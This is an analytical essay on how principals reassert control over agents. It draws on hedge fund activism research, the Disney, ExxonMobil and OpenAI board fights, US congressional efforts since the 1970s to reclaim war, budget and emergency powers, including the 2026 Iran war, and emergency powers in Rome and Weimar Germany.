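*Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance* (Brav, Jiang and colleagues, 2008) studies 1,059 cases from 2001 to 2006, drawn mostly from the filings US investors must make when they pass 5% of a company and want to influence it. The median stake first disclosed was 6.3%. Hedge funds made no specific demand in nearly half the cases. In the other 548, they achieved their main aim 40.6% of the time and part of it another 25.8%. Funds tried to remove a chief executive or chairman 59 times and succeeded in about 40% of them. In a further 29%, the chief executive or chairman stayed and adopted policies the fund wanted.

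In the 41 trading days around the announcement, the target companies' shares rose about 7% more than expected, and they did not fall back over the next year. On the median stake of $11.9 million, a 7% rise is worth about $830,000 before expenses, while the other shareholders in such a company would gain about $12.4 million. Most of the benefit still goes to shareholders who did nothing, which may be why funds mostly rely on talk and public criticism. Only 13% of the cases involved a contest to replace the board.

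The rise was largest when the fund wanted the company sold. It was too small to distinguish from chance in campaigns about governance, including attempts to remove the chief executive, after which shareholders would still have to find a better one.

Lawyers who defend companies against activists claimed that activists achieved the gains by harming the companies' later performance. *The Long-Term Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* (Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang, 2015) followed about 2,000 interventions for five years and found no later reversal in share prices or operating performance, even after the most hostile campaigns. But the targets had been doing badly beforehand, and such companies often recover without any help, so the result depends on which companies one compares them with.

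deHaan, Larcker and McClure (2018), in *Long-Term Economic Consequences of Hedge Fund Activist Interventions*, matched each target with a company whose profitability had recently been moving in the same direction as well as being at a similar level. The improvement in operating performance disappeared. The long-run gains in share price came mainly from the smallest fifth of targets, worth $22 million on average, and from companies that somebody later bought. The researchers also found no evidence that activists destroyed value.

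Other studies are more critical of activist hedge funds. Cremers, Masconale and Sepe (2016), in *Activist Hedge Funds and the Corporation*, report that targeted companies did worse in the long term than similar companies that were not targeted. Baker (2021), in *The Effects of Hedge Fund Activism*, found higher payouts to shareholders, less investment and fewer jobs, but no gain in operating performance and no significant long-term return.

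These studies disagree much more about whether the changes were good than about whether they happened. A fund with 6% of the shares can often make managers do something they would not otherwise have done, so owners can regain some real authority. The evidence that owners use it better than the managers did is weak, at least for large companies that stay independent.

### Disney in 2004

Michael Eisner had run the Walt Disney Company for nearly 20 years when Roy Disney, the founder's nephew, and his business partner Stanley Gold left its board in November 2003 to campaign against him. They blamed Eisner for weak animated films, the departure of talented executives and a split with the studio Pixar. *Campaign for Control of Disney Is in Full Swing* (Holson, 2004) reports that they wanted 35% of shareholders' votes to be withheld from Eisner. They chose that level because, under a rule the Securities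 and Exchange Commission had proposed, it could have let large shareholders put their own candidates on the company's ballot a year later. The commission never adopted the rule.

Disney's managers met more than 40 investors, analysts and governance experts, ran full-page newspaper advertisements and took analysts on helicopter rides over Disney World. Roy Disney and Gold sold T-shirts, but they gained much more when the public pension funds of eight states, including California and New Jersey, announced that they would withhold their votes.

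At Disney's annual meeting on 3 March 2004, shareholders cast about 1,008 million votes for Eisner and withheld about 772 million, or 43%. The vote could not remove anyone, however large the share withheld, because nobody was standing against the board, as Gold admitted in PBS's *Walt Disney Shareholders Meet*.

That evening the board removed Eisner as chairman but kept him as chief executive. It gave the chairmanship to George Mitchell, a director whom critics saw as Eisner's ally and from whom shareholders had withheld 24% of their votes. Orwall, Steinberg and Lublin reported in *Eisner Steps Down as Disney Chairman* that a hostile bid from the cable company Comcast gave Eisner some protection, because the directors did not want to dismiss their chief executive during it. The takeover bid, a supposed remedy for bad managers, therefore made the board less willing to use another remedy, dismissal.

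In September 2004 Eisner said he would leave in 2006. In February 2005 shareholders re-elected every director with at least 92% of the vote. Eisner left sooner than he had said, at the end of September 2005, almost 19 months after the revolt. His successor was Robert Iger, his deputy and preferred candidate. Iger made peace with Roy Disney and bought Pixar in 2006.

The owners had therefore removed an agent they had no legal power to dismiss that day, but the board chose his replacement. In the following years, many large US companies changed their rules to require a director who fails to win a majority of votes to offer to resign.

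### ExxonMobil in 2021

Engine No. 1, a new investment firm, owned about 0.02% of the oil company ExxonMobil when it nominated four candidates for the board's 12 seats. It told shareholders it expected to spend about $30 million on the campaign. Its shares were worth roughly $50 million, so ExxonMobil's share price would have had to rise by about 60% for the gain on them to cover that budget. Judged by that gain alone, the campaign made no sense, but the firm may have been trying to build its reputation, since it launched a fund for ordinary investors a month after the vote.

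ExxonMobil had just lost $22 billion in a year. Engine No. 1 argued that the company had spent badly, had too few directors with experience elsewhere in the energy industry, and had no credible plan for a world that burns less oil. This gave investors who cared about returns and investors who cared about the climate a reason to vote the same way. Three big pension funds backed the campaign early. The decisive votes came from the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which together held roughly a fifth of the shares. Each supported some of Engine No. 1's four candidates, and three of them won seats in May 2021.

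Berle and Means described companies owned by thousands of scattered shareholders. Today many shareholders invest through the same few fund managers, so a challenger may need to persuade only a handful of people. But these fund managers are themselves agents, voting on behalf of savers who mostly never hear about the votes.

The chief executive, Darren Woods, kept his job. ExxonMobil later announced more spending on low-carbon projects and a goal of net zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, which excludes emissions from the fuel its customers burn. In 2023 it agreed to buy the shale oil producer Pioneer for about $60 billion, and the board, including the new directors, approved the purchase unanimously. The share price rose steeply after 2021, mostly because oil prices rose.

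Investors who wanted a better-run oil company probably got what they voted for, but those who wanted a smaller one did not. The coalition had agreed on whom to put on the board but not on what the board should do, a problem that a single principal does not have.

### OpenAI in 2023

A non-profit board controlled OpenAI, so removing the chief executive did not require collective action by investors. No investor had a vote on the board, not even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion. On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman.

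The directors believed they could no longer rely on what Altman told them. One of them, Helen Toner, later testified in a court case that they had acted because of a pattern of behaviour, not a single cause, and that the pattern concerned his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight (Fortune, 2026). Another director, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, confirmed that he had written a memo for the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". A law firm that reviewed the episode for the next board concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

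The directors made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive and replaced her within days. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. According to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, over 750 employees, nearly the whole staff, signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft. Sutskever also signed, and later said he had wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman returned five days after his dismissal. Toner, Sutskever and one other director lost their seats, and Altman rejoined the board the following March.

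Nobody disputed the right of OpenAI's board to dismiss Sam Altman, but over the weekend the board went from needing a new chief executive to facing the loss of almost everyone who could do the work. Much of OpenAI's value lay in people who were free to leave and in computing power that Microsoft supplied, whereas Disney's lay in films, characters and theme parks that it owned. Disney's employees could not have taken those assets with them if they had quit in support of Michael Eisner, and they may even have wanted him gone. Animated Views, a fan site, published the dissidents' claim that 72.5% of the votes cast by the trustee of the staff retirement plan went against him.

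The directors might have kept more support if they had explained themselves to staff and to Microsoft, or had a successor ready. But many employees would still have had a lot to lose from a long fight, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion.

### Contests and votes in 2025 and 2026

*2026 Proxy Season Review* (Marchis-Mouren and Lapore, 2026) counted 95 activist campaigns at companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, in the first half of 2026, down from 376 two years earlier. The drop came from "exempt solicitations", in which a shareholder publishes an opinion on a vote without asking for anyone's proxy. These made up 93% of campaigns in 2024 and 61% in 2026. Other campaigns rose from about 26 to about 37. Full proxy contests went from 26 in 2024 to 46 in 2025 and 36 in 2026.

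Diligent, a governance software company, counted only 12 contests at US companies in the first half of 2026, a third fewer than a year before, so the two sources must define a contest differently. It also found that activists won 84 of 85 board seats by negotiation. Boards settle because activists could force a vote, much as the possibility of a hearing may restrain a federal agency. In a settlement, the fund and the board choose the new directors, and the other shareholders have no say until the next election.

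A shareholder proposal is the cheapest tool for a small owner. An SEC rule requires a company to print an eligible shareholder's proposal in its own voting papers, which removes almost all the cost of reaching the other owners. One man, John Chevedden, filed about 70% of the 305 governance proposals that Marchis-Mouren and Lapore counted in the first half of 2026. But most proposals are only advisory, and 30 of the 398 that reached a vote won a majority.

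Shareholder proposals are becoming harder to use. Until November 2025, SEC staff judged whether a company had good grounds for leaving a proposal out. Now, for most kinds of objection, the company only has to state that it has a reasonable basis for doing so, and a shareholder who disagrees has to sue. In the first season after the change, about 64% of proposals reached a vote, slightly more than in 2025, perhaps because companies feared being sued if they left proposals out.

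A 2025 Texas law goes further by letting listed companies based in the state choose to refuse proposals from anyone who owns less than $1 million of shares or 3% of the votes. They may also require the proposer to solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. That requirement brings back the cost that the federal rule had removed. In September 2025, SEC staff allowed ExxonMobil to offer small shareholders a standing instruction to vote their shares as the board recommends. Shareholders can cancel the instruction, but those who forget it will be close to the position that Berle and Means described.

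Large investors have too many votes to study each one, so they have long paid proxy advisers, chiefly ISS and Glass Lewis, to recommend how to vote. This lets many owners share the cost of one investigation. ISS sided with the activist funds in 23 of the 32 recommendations that Brav and colleagues found in the press. Fortune (2026) reported that JPMorgan's asset management business, which manages more than $7 trillion, dropped both firms in January 2026 in favour of its own AI system, Proxy IQ. According to Private Banker International, the system will analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and produce recommendations for portfolio managers.

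Cheaper analysis could give shareholders less reason to go along with managers, because they could study every vote. But a portfolio manager who accepts software's recommendations without reading them has only moved real authority from an adviser to the software. If other investors build similar systems on the same few language models, their votes may also share mistakes, as competing AI advisers' answers often do.

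The managers being judged will also adapt. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Review* already advises companies to consider how AI will interpret their disclosures. Shareholders have shown little interest in using their votes to supervise AI. They passed none of the 24 AI proposals filed in the first half of 2026, and proposals for new oversight structures or broader rules on responsible AI generally won 4% support or less, if they reached a vote.

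## How the US Congress took back powers from the presidency in the 1970s

Shareholders who want to overrule a chief executive have to persuade other shareholders to vote with them, and few employ anyone who could check the executive's work. The US Congress also has trouble acting together, because its 535 voting members seldom agree. But it can pass laws, withhold money and hire experts, and between 1972 and 1978 it did all three to take back powers that had passed to the president. Its staff records show how much expertise it gained and how much of that lasted.

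The president is only partly Congress's agent. He has his own voters, and the Constitution makes him commander in chief, so some of these disputes were about who held the power in the first place.

### What Congress had let go by 1972

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but President Truman sent troops to Korea in 1950 without asking for a vote. In 1964 Congress passed the Tonkin Gulf Resolution, which let President Johnson use force in Southeast Asia largely as he saw fit. Congress repealed it in 1971, but President Nixon continued the war. In *Dealing With an Out-of-Control President*, the historian Schlesinger (1973) listed this among Nixon's constitutional offences, along with an air war on Cambodia in 1969 and 1970 that Congress had neither authorised nor known about.

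Presidents had also taken the lead on spending. Since 1921 they had proposed a single national budget, prepared by their own budget office. Congress passed its spending bills one at a time, through separate committees, and never voted on the total. It had no forecasters, so it debated the economy using the president's figures.

Congress knew even less about secret work. In 1947 it created the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Council. According to an article from the Hoover Institution, the council consisted only of executive officials who reported to the president, and Congress did not reorganise its committees to match. A few senior members supervised the CIA and asked it few questions. Nixon also claimed a broad "executive privilege" to keep papers and advisers from Congress.

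*The Decline and Resurgence of Congress* (Sundquist, 1981) argues that Congress largely caused its own loss of power. For about 50 years, it accepted or even started its own decline by building up the presidency as the centre of government and organising itself to respond to presidents' proposals. Schlesinger's *The Imperial Presidency* (1973) puts more weight on the Second World War and the Cold War, when crises made presidents act fast and Congress grew used to letting them. In both accounts, Congress lost authority mainly by leaving decisions to presidents, who could make them more quickly.

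### Why a majority was ready to act

Members of Congress had complained about Vietnam for years without stopping the war. Impoundment, a president's refusal to spend money that Congress has appropriated, affected more of them directly because the money paid for projects in their districts. Earlier presidents had impounded funds occasionally, but by 1973 Nixon had withheld money from more than 100 federal programmes. In 1972 Congress overrode his veto of a clean water law that provided $11 billion for sewage works over two years, and he then released only $5 billion of it.

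Nixon argued that Congress could not control its own spending, and many members thought he had a point. In 1972 he asked for authority to keep the year's spending below $250 billion by making whatever cuts he chose. The House agreed but the Senate refused, so Congress set up a committee to design its own budget process.

Watergate then weakened Nixon. On 7 November 1973, less than three weeks after he had forced out the prosecutor investigating him, both houses overrode his veto of the War Powers Resolution. The House vote was 284 to 135, four more than the override needed. The Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act passed the next summer by 401 to 6 in the House and 75 to 0 in the Senate, and Nixon signed it four weeks before he resigned.

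The New Republic's *The Imperial Temptation* describes Congress in these years as seized by a "temporary passion" to prevent future Vietnams and Watergates. That passion was enough to pass laws, but enforcing some of them would require later majorities.

### Staff and research offices

Congress also hired people. The figures below come from Brookings' *Congressional Staff and Operating Expenses* (2019).

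| | 1972 | 1979 | 1994 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee staff, both houses | 1,661 | 3,178 | 3,004 | 1,998 |
| Congressional Research Service | 479 | 847 | 835 | 609 |
| Government Accountability Office (audit) | 4,742 | 5,303 | 4,572 | 2,989 |
| Congressional Budget Office | 0 | 207 | 218 | 235 |
| Office of Technology Assessment | 0 | 145 | 143 | 0 |
| Legislative branch budget, $ million | 564 | 1,125 | 2,270 | 4,300 |

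Committee staff almost doubled in seven years. The budget also doubled, but consumer prices rose by about 74% over the same period, so the real increase was only about 15%. Congress therefore rebuilt its expertise quickly and fairly cheaply. This was easier because the economists and lawyers it wanted already worked in universities, think tanks and the executive branch, so Congress did not have to train them.

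The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) opened in 1975. Brookings' *Congress has a staffing problem too* explains that CBO helped offset the information advantage Nixon had seemed to get from his own budget office. CBO forecasts the economy, projects revenue and spending under existing law, and estimates what bills would cost. The budget committees, also new at the time, use its figures to draft a resolution that sets total spending and revenue for the year.

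CBO has contradicted presidents even when their party ran Congress. In 1994 the Clinton administration claimed that its health plan would cut deficits by about $59 billion over six years, and CBO estimated that it would add $74 billion. In 2017 CBO found that the House Republicans' plan to replace Barack Obama's health law would leave 23 million more people uninsured within a decade. Neither plan became law, though both also faced plenty of opposition for other reasons.

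No one is required to act on CBO's estimates. In 2025 CBO estimated that the Senate's version of President Trump's tax and spending bill would add about $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years. Senate Republicans adopted a different baseline, which treated the extension of existing tax cuts as free, and passed the bill. The budget process has also failed to keep Congress on schedule, with all regular spending bills finished on time in only four years since the new timetable took effect.

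The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in 1972, studied subjects such as energy, medicine and weapons. A board with equal numbers from each party governed it. In 1984 it published a sceptical study of President Reagan's hopes for missile defence in space. Critics thought its reports were slow and duplicated other bodies' work. The Republicans who won Congress in 1994 had promised to cut Congress's own spending. In 1995 they stopped funding OTA, which had cost $22 million a year, less than 1% of the legislative budget. They also cut House committee staff by 39% in one year.

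Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it. The office would then have to recruit staff again and win back the trust of both parties. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has taken over some of OTA's work and set up a team for it in 2019.

Congress retains less expertise than its staff numbers suggest. The share of representatives' personal staff working in their home districts rose from 22.5% in 1972 to 47.3% in 2016. District staff mostly help voters with matters such as pensions and passports. *House of Representatives Staff Levels* (Petersen, 2021) found that the House had about 2% more staff in 2021 than in 1977, but that the balance had shifted from committees to members' personal offices.

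Federal spending has also grown much faster than GAO's staff. GAO had one employee for every $95 million of federal spending in 1979 and one for every $1.1 billion in 2009, about four times as much after adjusting for inflation. This ratio is a crude measure, since many of the more than 14,000 people GAO employed in 1946 were clerks who checked individual payments. Even so, most of the decline in staffing since 1979 came after Congress chose to cut the office, and it is unlikely that auditors became productive enough to make up for it.

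### The intelligence inquiries

In December 1974 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on Americans at home. The Senate set up a committee under Frank Church to investigate, and the House held its own inquiry. Church's committee found that the CIA had plotted to kill foreign leaders and that the FBI had tried to ruin Martin Luther King. It also found that the National Security Agency (NSA) had obtained copies of telegrams entering and leaving the country for decades.

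Each house then created a permanent intelligence committee. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which generally requires the government to get an order from a special court before wiretapping suspected foreign agents inside the United States.

The CBO can make its own budget estimates, but an intelligence committee can hardly investigate a programme it doesn't know about. After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush let the NSA intercept some Americans' international calls without court orders, and his administration told only a few members of Congress. The rest learned of it from the *New York Times* in 2005. In 2008 Congress legalised much of what the NSA had been doing, under a law that had the court approve general procedures for targeting foreigners abroad rather than each individual target. In 2015 Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone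 records, which the contractor Edward Snowden had revealed, but President Obama also wanted that change.

### Two clocks

The War Powers Resolution gives the president 48 hours to report to Congress after sending forces into hostilities. He must then withdraw them within 60 days unless Congress declares war or specifically authorises their use, though he can take up to 30 more days if the safety of the troops requires it. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025) explains that Congress can also order the troops out sooner by concurrent resolution, which both houses pass by simple majority and which does not go to the president.

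The War Powers Resolution's 60-day clock was supposed to work even if Congress did nothing, but nobody has managed to enforce it. The resolution does not define "hostilities", and judges have dismissed members' lawsuits over it. In 2011 the Obama administration kept bombing Libya after 60 days, arguing that the operation was too limited to count as hostilities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution*, every president since 1973 has considered the law's central features unconstitutional, and in 1995 the House came within 17 votes of repealing them. Some people read the clock as permission to fight for 60 days for any reason, although the resolution expressly gives the president no new authority to use force.

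Control of spending was a more effective tool for Congress in 1973. In June it voted to cut off money for bombing Cambodia, but Nixon vetoed the bill and the House failed to override him. Congress then put the ban into spending bills that he needed to keep the government running. Vetoing those bills would have blocked the rest of the money too, so he accepted a deadline of 15 August, and the bombing stopped that day.

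The 1974 act set a similar deadline for impoundments. Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026) explains that a president who wants to cancel spending must send Congress a rescission request, and may freeze the money for 45 days of continuous session. Congress can approve the cut through a fast-track bill that senators cannot filibuster. If it does not do so in that time, he must release the money, and the head of GAO can sue him if he refuses. The act also let him delay spending within the year, unless either house voted to stop him.

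### INS v. Chadha

That power to stop a delay was a legislative veto. Congress would delegate a power on the condition that one or both houses could cancel any use of it by simple majority, without the president's signature. According to the Miller Center's *Shared powers*, Congress first used the legislative veto in a 1939 law on reorganising the executive branch and eventually put it into more than 200 statutes.

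Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya, had overstayed his visa. Immigration officials decided to let him stay, under a law that allowed either house of Congress to cancel such decisions, and in 1975 the House cancelled this one. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled for him by seven to two. The Court reasoned that the House had changed his legal rights, which Congress can do only by making law. Under the Constitution, a bill becomes law only if both houses pass it and the president signs it, or if two-thirds of each house override his veto. The Senate had not voted on Chadha's case, and Congress had not sent the president anything to sign.

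The Court left the officials' power to suspend deportations in place and removed only the House's power to overrule them. The ruling had the same effect on many other laws. Suppose 60% of each house object to something a president has done with a delegated power. Before 1983 they could cancel it. Now they have to pass a law. The president who made the decision will usually veto it, and 60% is not enough to override him. If everyone votes, he can keep his decision with the support of 34 senators or 146 representatives.

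The legislative veto had made delegation contingent, in Aghion and Tirole's terms, because Congress could review the agent's decision and stop it. The Court left the delegation in place but made it much harder for Congress to stop the agent's decisions. The ruling also weakened the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which had relied on the legislative veto.

Delays in spending were an exception. In 1987 an appeals court decided that Congress would never have let presidents delay spending for policy reasons unless Congress could veto the delays, so the president lost that power along with Congress's veto. Congress put the limit into law the same year. Talking Points Memo's *Russ Vought Insists He Has a Neat Trick to Override Congress* quotes a former White House budget adviser who points out that disliking a programme is still not a lawful reason to delay its funding.

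Congress also kept some vetoes by informal agreement. It still writes clauses that require agencies to get a committee's approval before moving money around. These clauses are probably unenforceable, but agencies often comply because they will need the committee's goodwill next year.

In 1983, Congress created a second way to order withdrawal from a war, a joint resolution that gets fast-track treatment in the Senate. A joint resolution has the force of law, but the president can veto it. Iran Front Page's *US Senate refutes limiting Trump’s military authority on Iran* reports that Trump vetoed two war-powers measures in his first term. One of them, in 2020, would have stopped him from attacking Iran without permission. Majorities in both houses had passed it, but the Senate's vote to override was 49 to 44, short of the two-thirds needed.

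### The war with Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 without authorisation from Congress. The 60-day limit ran out around 1 May, and that day Trump told congressional leaders that hostilities had "terminated". According to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance latest attempt to limit Trump's Iran war powers*, his administration argued that a ceasefire on 7 April had stopped the 60-day count. Fighting resumed on 7 July, and Trump sent Congress a new notification.

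Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, counted another 60 days from that notification. CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support* reports that he voted in September to end the war because those 60 days had passed. He seems to have accepted that the count restarted, even though he voted against the president. A president who can restart the count by pausing a war can fight for much longer than 60 days without Congress's approval.

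Congress voted once to end the war in Iran, when the Senate on 23 June approved a concurrent resolution that the House had already passed. Murray, in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran*, reports that Trump ignored it. His administration said it was not legally binding, and administrations of both parties have taken that view of concurrent resolutions for decades. WFTV's *Senate Republicans block latest Democratic effort to end the war in Iran* reports that Trump berated Republican senators at a private lunch the day after the Senate vote, and that enough of them changed sides to defeat a separate measure.

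Voters punished the president's party in the midterm elections on 3 November, and a poll later that month found that 31% of Americans approved of the war. The Senate still rejected another concurrent resolution on 19 November, by 51 to 48. *Backing Trump, US Senate Republicans block Iran war resolution* (2026) reports that this was the 21st war-powers vote in Congress since the war began, and puts the war's cost at more than $47 billion by late October.

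*Reasserting Congressional War Powers* (Ruhl, 2026) argues that the War Powers Resolution has failed and proposes amendments to strengthen it. The duty to report to Congress has lasted best. Trump rejected Congress's order to withdraw but still told Congress when the fighting restarted.

### Cancelling money by waiting

If a president sends his request so late that the money expires before the 45-day period ends, Congress's inaction cancels the spending instead of releasing it. Budget experts call this a pocket rescission. GAO considers it illegal, but the Cato Institute points out that the 1974 act does not directly address it, so presidents have faced no consequences for trying it.

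In 2025 Congress approved about $9 billion of Trump's cuts through the normal procedure. He then canceled $4.9 billion in foreign aid with the first pocket rescission in nearly 50 years. The UnPopulist's *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services* notes that the Supreme Court let this stand without deciding whether it was legal, because the plaintiffs probably had no right to sue.

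Trump did it again on 25 September 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended and with the House away until November. He cancelled about $810 million, much of it for domestic programmes. His legal case may be weaker now, according to Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*, because the Court's earlier decision gave heavy weight to the president's authority over foreign affairs. Four days later, GAO found that he could not withhold the money.

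Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate's spending committee, called the cancellation a clear violation of the law. But her party's leaders had already refused to bar presidents from sending such requests in the last three months of the fiscal year. Brendan Boyle, the senior Democrat on the House Budget Committee, has proposed making the White House release money at least 90 days before it expires. That would probably close the gap if a president signed it or Congress attached it to a spending bill he needed.

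### Expertise and the will to use it

In 1981, Sundquist saw "solid ground for optimism as well as cause for foreboding" in the resurgence. Rudalevige was gloomier in *The New Imperial Presidency* (2005), which described how the new framework had slowly eroded. In his essay *Imperial presidency, invisible Congress* (2005), he gives two reasons for the erosion. Presidents had kept great powers, including the veto, appointments and executive orders, and Congress had consistently failed to enforce its own laws. He thinks legislators often care more about avoiding blame than about making decisions.

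Part of the disagreement arises because Sundquist wrote before *Chadha* and before the cuts of 1995. He could see that Congress had hired thousands of people, but not whether it would keep them. It kept many, and CBO was larger in 2015 than in 1979. Such offices are fairly easy to maintain because presidents by custom leave Congress's own budget alone, and an estimate does not need anyone's signature. Their main weakness is that a congressional majority that does not value their work can close them, as one did with OTA.

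Rudalevige is more convincing about the laws that depend on votes. Congress's trouble in 2026 is mostly a failure of will, as he argues, and lack of expertise explains little of it. Members knew roughly what the war cost and when 60 days had passed, and GAO had told them that the spending cuts were illegal. They could have acted on pocket rescissions years earlier, since experts had discussed that gap in the law for decades.

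The war is a harder case for him. In June both houses voted to end it, which would have been enough under the procedure Congress wrote in 1973. But *Chadha* had since made that procedure doubtful, and Congress was far short of the two-thirds it would need to override a veto. Still, senators changed sides a day later, which suggests that the majority was fragile anyway, and party loyalty probably matters here as much as the law does.

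The next Congress will be a better test. Outlook India's *Senate Blocks Iran War Powers Resolution 51-48* reports that from January 2027 Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and a projected 258 in the House. Even if they all voted together, they would be 11 senators and 32 representatives short of overriding a veto. Refusing money takes only a majority in one house, if that majority is willing to let a whole spending bill fail. Tim Kaine, the Democratic senator behind many of the war-powers votes, has said his party is considering using the next funding bill, as Congress did over Cambodia. Opponents will probably accuse members who try this of abandoning troops in combat, the kind of blame Rudalevige thinks legislators try hardest to avoid.

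## Whether emergency powers end

Congress had set no end date for most of the powers it tried to recover in the 1970s. Emergency powers should be easier to take back, because whoever grants them usually means them to last only as long as the crisis. The Roman Republic granted temporary emergency powers for about three centuries before two of its generals broke the system.

### The Roman dictatorship

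Two consuls headed the Roman state, and each could block the other. In a crisis the Senate could ask one of them to name a dictator, who could give orders to both. The consul almost always named someone other than himself, for a particular task such as fighting a war, calming unrest or holding an election. Romans expected a dictator to resign once he had done the job, and he could not stay in office longer than six months.

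The Romans admired Cincinnatus, who supposedly left his farm in 458 BC, rescued a trapped army and resigned after about two weeks. Much of this is probably legend, since the surviving accounts date from more than four centuries later. In a less flattering story, Lucius Manlius became dictator in 363 BC to hammer a ritual nail into a temple wall during a plague, but began raising an army instead. The tribunes, who represented the common people, forced him to resign.

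Still, Rome appointed dozens of dictators up to 202 BC, and there is no reliable record of one who turned the office into lasting power. The named task probably helped, because other officials could see when a dictator had gone beyond it. The consuls and tribunes also stayed in office, and most soldiers were citizens serving for a season, so few people might have been willing to obey a dictator who overstayed.

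The Roman dictatorship fell out of use after 202 BC, perhaps because its six-month term was too short for the long wars Rome now fought overseas. Sulla revived it in 82 BC after taking Rome with his own army. Both consuls were dead, so an interim official had the assembly pass a law making Sulla dictator, though in practice Sulla had chosen himself. The law gave him the task of restoring the state and set no fixed term. He had many of his opponents killed, rewrote the constitution, and resigned within about three years, though nobody could have forced him to.

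Caesar's first dictatorship, in 49 BC, lasted eleven days, during which he held the elections that made him consul. In 46 he received the office for ten years, and early in 44 for life. A group of senators murdered him weeks later, and the consul Mark Antony abolished the dictatorship by law. But the Romans did not get the authority back, because Augustus then gathered similar powers under other titles.

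### Article 48 of the Weimar constitution

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president take emergency measures, and suspend several basic rights, if public order was seriously disturbed or in danger. He had to inform the Reichstag, Germany's parliament, immediately and withdraw any measure it objected to. But Article 48 set no time limit on the measures, and another article let him dissolve the Reichstag.

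The first president, Friedrich Ebert, used Article 48 more than a hundred times, mostly against uprisings and during the economic crisis of 1923, and ordinary lawmaking resumed afterwards. In July 1930 the Reichstag rejected a budget, and President Hindenburg imposed it by decree. When a narrow majority voted to cancel the decree, Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag and issued a new version before the elections, in which the Nazis rose from 12 seats to 107. The Social Democrats then tolerated government by decree, partly because they feared the result of another election. In 1932 the Reichstag passed five laws, while Hindenburg issued about sixty emergency decrees.

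After the Reichstag fire in February 1933, President Hindenburg signed a decree suspending civil liberties "until further notice", and it stayed in force until 1945. The Enabling Act, passed the following month, let Hitler's government make laws without the Reichstag. It was due to expire after four years, but by 1937 the Reichstag contained only Nazis and non-members sitting as the party's guests, and it renewed the act.

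A better-drafted constitution might not have saved the Weimar Republic. From July 1932 the Nazis and Communists together held a majority of seats in the Reichstag, so they could block any government, but they would not form one together. The events of 1930 are a clearer test of whether emergency powers can be taken back, because a majority was willing to do so and the president, who held the powers, could dissolve the Reichstag.

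### Who has to act

Anyone designing an emergency power has to decide who declares the emergency, who can end it, and what happens if nobody acts. The Weimar constitution left it to the Reichstag to object. A Roman dictator's term expired even if nobody acted, and he could not renew it himself. The United States tried to combine the two approaches.

In 1973 a Senate committee found that four old emergencies were still in effect, the earliest being Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended the powers that presidents held under all four, after two years' notice. A new emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. The act, as printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*, also requires each house to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending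 the emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) describes a fast-track procedure meant to let a simple majority force that vote.

Diamond (2026) explains in *One Emergency After Another* that the National Emergencies Act's main check was a legislative veto, which the *Chadha* ruling struck down. Congress now needs a two-thirds vote in each house to end an emergency that the president wants to keep.

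| Power | Who declares | Who can end it against the holder's wishes | If nobody acts | Who can extend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman dictatorship, to 202 BC | A consul | Nobody formally | Ends within six months | Nobody, without a new appointment |
| Article 48 | The president | The Reichstag, unless he dissolves it | Continues | No extension needed |
| US emergency, as designed in 1976 | The president | A simple majority of both houses | Ends after a year | The president |
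| US emergency, since 1983 | The president | Two-thirds of both houses | Ends after a year | The president |

The last column matters most in the American case. An automatic end date protects the principal if the agent needs someone else's consent to keep its powers past that date. Under the American law, the agent only has to publish a notice.

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026, of which presidents had made or renewed 47 in the previous year. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* counts 48 in force. In an article for the History Channel, Little (2025) traces the oldest still in force to November 1979, when Jimmy Carter froze Iranian property during the hostage crisis. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency. A second emergency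 concerning Iran technically lapsed in 2018 because the president renewed it two months late.

These numbers make the problem look worse than it is. Presidents have themselves revoked about a third of the 91 emergencies, although they sometimes declared a replacement at the same time. Most of the emergencies still in force are the legal basis for sanctions on foreign people and governments. Congress has often supported those sanctions, so its failure to end the emergencies is weak evidence that it can't.

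We can learn more from the cases in which Congress objected. In 2019 both houses voted to end an emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, but he vetoed the resolution. President Biden ended that emergency on his first day in office, and Trump reinstated it exactly four years later. The Covid-19 emergency is the only one on the list that Congress ended. A sponsor of the resolution ending it recalled in the Congressional Record that Biden opposed the resolution at first but signed it after many members of both parties backed it. Biden had already planned to let the emergency end a month later.

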